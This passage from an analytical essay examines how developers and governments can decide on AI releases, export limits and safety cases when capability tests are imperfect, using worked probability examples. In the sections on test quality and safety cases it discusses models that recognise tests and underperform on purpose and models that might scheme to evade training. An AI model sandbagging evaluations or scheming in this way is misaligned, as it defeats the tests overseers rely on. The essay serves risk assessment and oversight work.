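Doctors have a similar rule for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who advised treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment, and the harm is what a healthy one suffers from it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can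 kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same factor in both the probability and the harm. For example, a developer would underestimate a model's risk if it reduced both *p* and M because few people would attempt an attack. If *p* is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability, M should allow for the possibility that nobody uses it. If *p* is the chance of an attack, M should be the full harm from that attack.

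### What a better test is worth

When M is 20 times H, the test in the example can't change the decision. The chance of danger is 20% before the test, 7.7% after a clean result and 64% after a flag, all above the 4.8% line. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medicine, that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does. A developer that released only the models with clean results would do worse than one that held every model. The table gives the expected loss for all 1,000 models, in multiples of H.

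| Policy | M = 10H | M = 20H |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every model | 800 | 800 |
| Release every model | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Follow the test that finds 70% of dangerous models | 680 | 1,280 |
| Follow a better test that finds 90% | 280 | 480 |

The better test clears 740 models, 20 of which are dangerous, so a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. That is low enough for release under either assumption about how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to withhold a safe one. Better elicitation can therefore settle a decision even when people disagree about that comparison.

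Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule in terms of odds, which makes it easier to see how good a test has to be. In the example, the odds that the model is dangerous start at 1 to 4. If M is 20 times H, those odds must fall to 1 to 20 before release, so a clean result has to cut them fivefold. The weaker test cuts them only threefold, because safe models are three times as likely as dangerous ones to pass it (90% against 30%). The better test cuts them ninefold, which is enough.

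The rarer a failure is, the more test prompts a regulator needs to rule it out with confidence. Kaur considers a regulator that starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks missing a danger is 100 times as bad as a delay. Suppose an unsafe model would give harmful answers to 1% of test prompts and an acceptable model to 0.5%. The regulator would need to see 915 prompts without a single harmful answer before accepting the model. If both rates were 100 times lower, it would need about 92,000. For the rarest failures, Kaur advises regulators to look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

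The 70% and 10% are invented, and nobody knows the real figures. Kaur suggests estimating the detection rate by running the test on a reference model known to have the ability. Developers routinely build such models, Kaur says, but almost never report the result. The password-locked models described earlier could serve as reference models. The estimate would be too high if the new model recognised the test and held back while the reference model did not. The false alarm rate is harder to estimate, because that requires models known to be safe but otherwise as capable as the new one.

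The decision also depends on the starting figure of 20%. If it were 10%, a clean result on the weaker test would leave a 3.6% chance that the model is dangerous, and the developer could release it at either cost ratio. If it were 40%, the same result would leave an 18% chance, and the developer should withhold it at both ratios. A decision-maker should therefore try several starting figures and see whether the decision changes.

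### When a second clean test adds little

A developer could give the 780 models that passed the weaker test a second test of the same quality. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test catches 42 of the 60 dangerous models and wrongly flags 72 of the 720 safe ones. That leaves 18 dangerous models among the 666 that passed both tests, or 2.7%, the same as after one clean result on the better test. But if both tests fail for the same reason, so that every model gets the same result twice, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous stays at 7.7%.

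Real pairs of tests probably fall in between. Suppose 30 of the 60 missed models had recognised the first test and underperformed, and would do the same on the second. The second test would catch 21 of the other 30, leaving 39 dangerous models among the 687 that passed both. Each of those 687 would have a 5.7% chance of being dangerous, so a developer using the 4.8% threshold should still withhold a model that had passed two tests.

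A second test therefore adds most when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. For example, an evaluator might follow a test that relied on prompts with one that trains the model further, or a written test with a laboratory trial.

Evaluators can also overcount trials within a single test. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. To repeat it independently, someone else would have to start from the beginning.

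### How the line moves with the decision

How bad each error is depends on how a developer releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that misuse thresholds should be based on expected harm and account for the conditions of release. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that a capability may pose a manageable risk in one context and an intolerable one in another, depending on safeguards and current threats. The table applies the hold rule to three kinds of release, again with invented cost ratios.

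| Decision | M as a multiple of H | Hold if the chance of danger exceeds | Cut in odds needed, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | 3 | 25% | None |
| General release | 10 to 20 | 9.1% to 4.8% | 2.5 to 5 times |
| Publication of weights | 100 | 1.0% | 25 times |

With these numbers, a developer could give a model to a few trusted users even before the test, and would withhold it only after a flag. Limited release also provides information that tests may miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The low cost ratio depends on this kind of response. If a model can do serious damage before anyone steps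 in, M is much higher, even with few users.

General release requires real evidence of safety, but the developer can still add safeguards, which lower M. A model with a 7.7% chance of danger could become acceptable if better filters and monitoring reduced M from 20 times H to 10 times H. The developer would then need evidence that those safeguards work.

Even the better test is not enough to justify publishing weights, because a clean result leaves a 2.7% chance of danger. Clean results from two such tests with independent errors would reduce it to 0.3%. But the estimated chance of danger should be higher for this decision, since it has to include abilities that outsiders might bring out years later. Supporters of open weights could reply that the ratio of 100 is too high, because a hold also deprives researchers and defenders of a useful model. If they are right about the size of that loss,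 a higher chance of danger would be acceptable.

### Export limits and what foreigners can get elsewhere

An export limit prevents harm only if foreign attackers can't get the same help from another model. Export officials use the term "foreign availability" for whether such an alternative exists. In the hold rule, M should include only the harm that the limit would prevent.

Suppose unrestricted foreign access to a dangerous model would cause harm equal to 20 times H. If attackers could do nine-tenths of that harm with other models, limiting access would prevent harm equal to only twice H, and the probability of danger needed to justify the limit would rise from 4.8% to 33%. A government should then limit access to a flagged model, which has a 64% chance of being dangerous, but not to one with a clean result. If attackers could do all of the harm with other models, no test result could justify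 the limit.

The benefit of an export limit changes with time. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September Mozilla report that put open-weight models, many of them Chinese, just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Limiting exports of a leading model might therefore delay access to similar capabilities by about four months, which could be valuable if companies used the time to repair their software. But the estimate is for general capability, and the lag may be much longer or shorter for a particular dangerous task. A government should repeat the comparison every few months and lift the limit once it no longer prevents much harm.

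To measure foreign availability, evaluators must give rival models the same tasks as the restricted model, with equally good elicitation, and include harder tasks than those in Anthropic's retest after the order on Fable 5. They should also test American models that the order leaves on sale, since foreigners can use those too. They should consider how much skill and computing power each model requires, because a rival that only experts can use is a poor substitute for a model that helps beginners.

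A developer facing an export limit benefits if rival models look strong, so a government shouldn't rely on the developer's comparison alone. If officials have already decided on the limit, the government's own testers have an incentive to make rival models look weak.

### Safety cases and the argument from inability

A capability test is only part of the reasoning behind a release. Developers are starting to set out the full reasoning in safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

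The simplest safety case is an argument from inability, which claims that a model could not cause serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list total inability as one of four kinds of argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer would make an inability argument, by dividing the claim into several capability red lines and giving evidence that the model crosses none of them. That evidence usually comes from capability tests, so anything the tests miss weakens the argument.

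According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers' main safety argument at the time was that their models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI can no longer make that argument about Astra's cyber abilities, which it rates as Critical. A developer in this position has to argue that its controls would stop the model from causing harm, or that the model can be trusted not to. Anthropic prepared for this in 2024 by sketching safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out dangerous abilities.

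Some safeguards don't depend on knowing how capable the model is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that if a model can underperform on purpose, every statement about its capability contains an error of unknown size. Its example case therefore relies on physical safeguards and on checks of the code the model produces. With these safeguards the developer doesn't need a capability score, but still needs evidence that the checks would catch code from a model more capable than expected.

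In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and several layers of protection, so that it depended less on any one safeguard.

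### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in an inability argument about cyber attacks. They examined a small part of it, the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect every such attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within five more days, and the developer to shut the model down within one more. With four supporting assumptions, the claim has seven components.

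If the components are independent and all of them have to be true, the confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each. With 90% confidence in each of the seven components, confidence in the claim is only 48%. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. A full safety case has many more components. Even 95% confidence would leave a 5% chance that the claim is false, which would exceed the 4.8% threshold if a false claim meant a dangerous model.

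The components may not be independent. The same staff and budget might support both the monitoring and the shutdown, so they could work or fail together. With 90% confidence in each of the seven components, overall confidence would be 90% if the doubts about them overlapped completely and 30% if they never overlapped. The independence assumption also penalises a thorough developer that divides its argument into more steps. A developer can raise its confidence by finding a second line of evidence for the same claim, but only if the two lines don't share a cause of failure.

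A more basic objection is that the numbers are guesses. Barrett and colleagues estimated the strength of several doubts with a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise, but they used AI models in place of the experts. The resulting estimates were a 68% chance that overall test scores would miss real abilities and a 19% chance that models would scheme to get around further training. The answers varied little across ten runs, but the models may have repeated the same mistake every time.

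Barrett and colleagues accept that the numbers are hard to justify, but argue that producing them improves the safety case by showing developers which doubts matter most and where more evidence would help. They also recommend bringing in outside reviewers to find flaws. Moreover, anyone who releases a model is already acting as if the chance of danger is below some threshold, and writing the estimate down lets others challenge it. These are good reasons to make the calculation, but they don't make a result of 95% sufficient grounds for release.

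### Margins and precautionary designations

A developer can allow for abilities that an evaluation missed by using a safety margin, which means acting before a model's score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the developer thinks better elicitation might add 15 points, it could introduce safeguards at 35%.

A margin, like any lower threshold, also produces more false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lower cut-off raises the share of dangerous models flagged in the first example from 70% to 90%, and the share of safe models flagged from 10% to 25%. The developer misses 40 fewer dangerous models but needlessly holds 120 more safe ones. The margin is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than three times as bad as needlessly holding a safe one. It therefore makes sense for general release at the ratios used above, but may not for an export limit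 when similar models are available abroad.

Evaluators would have to estimate a separate margin for each test, because in the elicitation experiments a larger budget or a better harness added dozens of points on some tests and almost nothing on others.

Developers can also use a benchmark that is easy to run as an early warning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to halt development if a model passes certain benchmark thresholds before adequate tests for dangerous capabilities are ready. Under this rule, the developer can't treat the lack of a good test as evidence of safety. The reviewers still wanted the developer to explain what would count as sufficient mitigation if a test did find a dangerous capability.

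A precautionary designation means that a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold without having shown that it has. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest security to all work involving Astra because the model "may have a critical level of cyber capability". Many training and evaluation jobs stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, with safety work given priority. The hold rule supports such a step even when the danger is fairly unlikely, as long as a few weeks of delay would do little harm compared with the theft or escape of a dangerous model.

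If a developer gives every new model the same designation, though, the label no longer distinguishes the models. This practice may also reduce the pressure to build better tests. A developer could limit both problems by publishing its estimate of the danger and stating what evidence would lead it to remove the designation.

### Whether to act on imperfect tests

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues that it is a mistake either to trust evaluations or to ignore them. Even a bad evaluation provides some information if people understand what it measured, he argues, and policymakers who reject imperfect tests usually end up with no evidence. For a result to be useful, they need to know exactly what the testers did, what the score implies and what action should follow. He adds that information has no formal value if it doesn't change what anyone does.

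The worked example supports both parts of this argument. When M was ten times H, the weaker test reduced the expected loss from 800 to 680, so ignoring it would have been a mistake. When M was 20 times H, the same test still provided information, but not enough to justify any release. Manheim is right that an imperfect test is better than none, provided the decision-maker is free to conclude that the test isn't good enough to justify release.

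Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that decision-makers will have that freedom. Under the policy he criticises, a company would have to halt development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He thinks companies would probably continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. He also objects that a rule about deployment does nothing about theft of a company's models or methods, and may take effect too late.

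Westover prefers rules that don't depend on a test, at least as a stopgap. A government could ban the use of models less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power that companies use for that research. An inspector can check a model's age or a company's computing use more easily than a model's hidden abilities, and a developer can't get around these rules by testing badly.

These rules amount to holding every model, dangerous or not. In the worked example, holding every model was better than following the weaker test when M was 20 times H, but much worse than following the better test at either ratio. The case for such rules is therefore strongest when a missed danger would do great harm and tests are poor. But a six-month limit only delays the decision, because someone still has to judge the risk when it ends. Westover agrees that risk assessment should inform the pace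 of development, and wants governments to develop a proper science of it in the meantime. He also lists overlong pauses among the dangers of relying on safety cases, because they could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary take the lead. The same objection applies to fixed limits that nobody reviews.

OpenAI instead supports mandatory national safety requirements based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). These would burden weaker models less than a blanket delay, but they would work only as well as the tests that measure capability.

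Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, object to treating evaluation as a single hurdle before release. They point out that benchmarks and red-teaming (simulated attacks to find a model's weaknesses) cover a short period and can't show what effect a system has once people use it. They want legally grounded evaluation to continue after deployment, with pilots, randomised trials, quality checks and regular measurement of results. American law already requires federal agencies to evaluate their programmes in similar ways, and under government guidance agencies should protect their right to test the AI they buy. Private buyers have no such protection. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the AI system.

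Continuing to evaluate a model after release reduces the harm from a missed danger, because someone notices it sooner. If this halved M from 20 times H to ten times, a developer could release the model with a 7.7% chance of being dangerous, which it would otherwise have to withhold. This works best for harms that are frequent enough to measure and small enough to correct.

A legal duty to evaluate doesn't guarantee useful results either. Ho and colleagues report that when a 1993 law tied federal agencies' budgets to their performance, agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet. AI developers would have the same incentive if they chose their own tests and thresholds, so a law requiring evaluations would need to give that choice to someone else.
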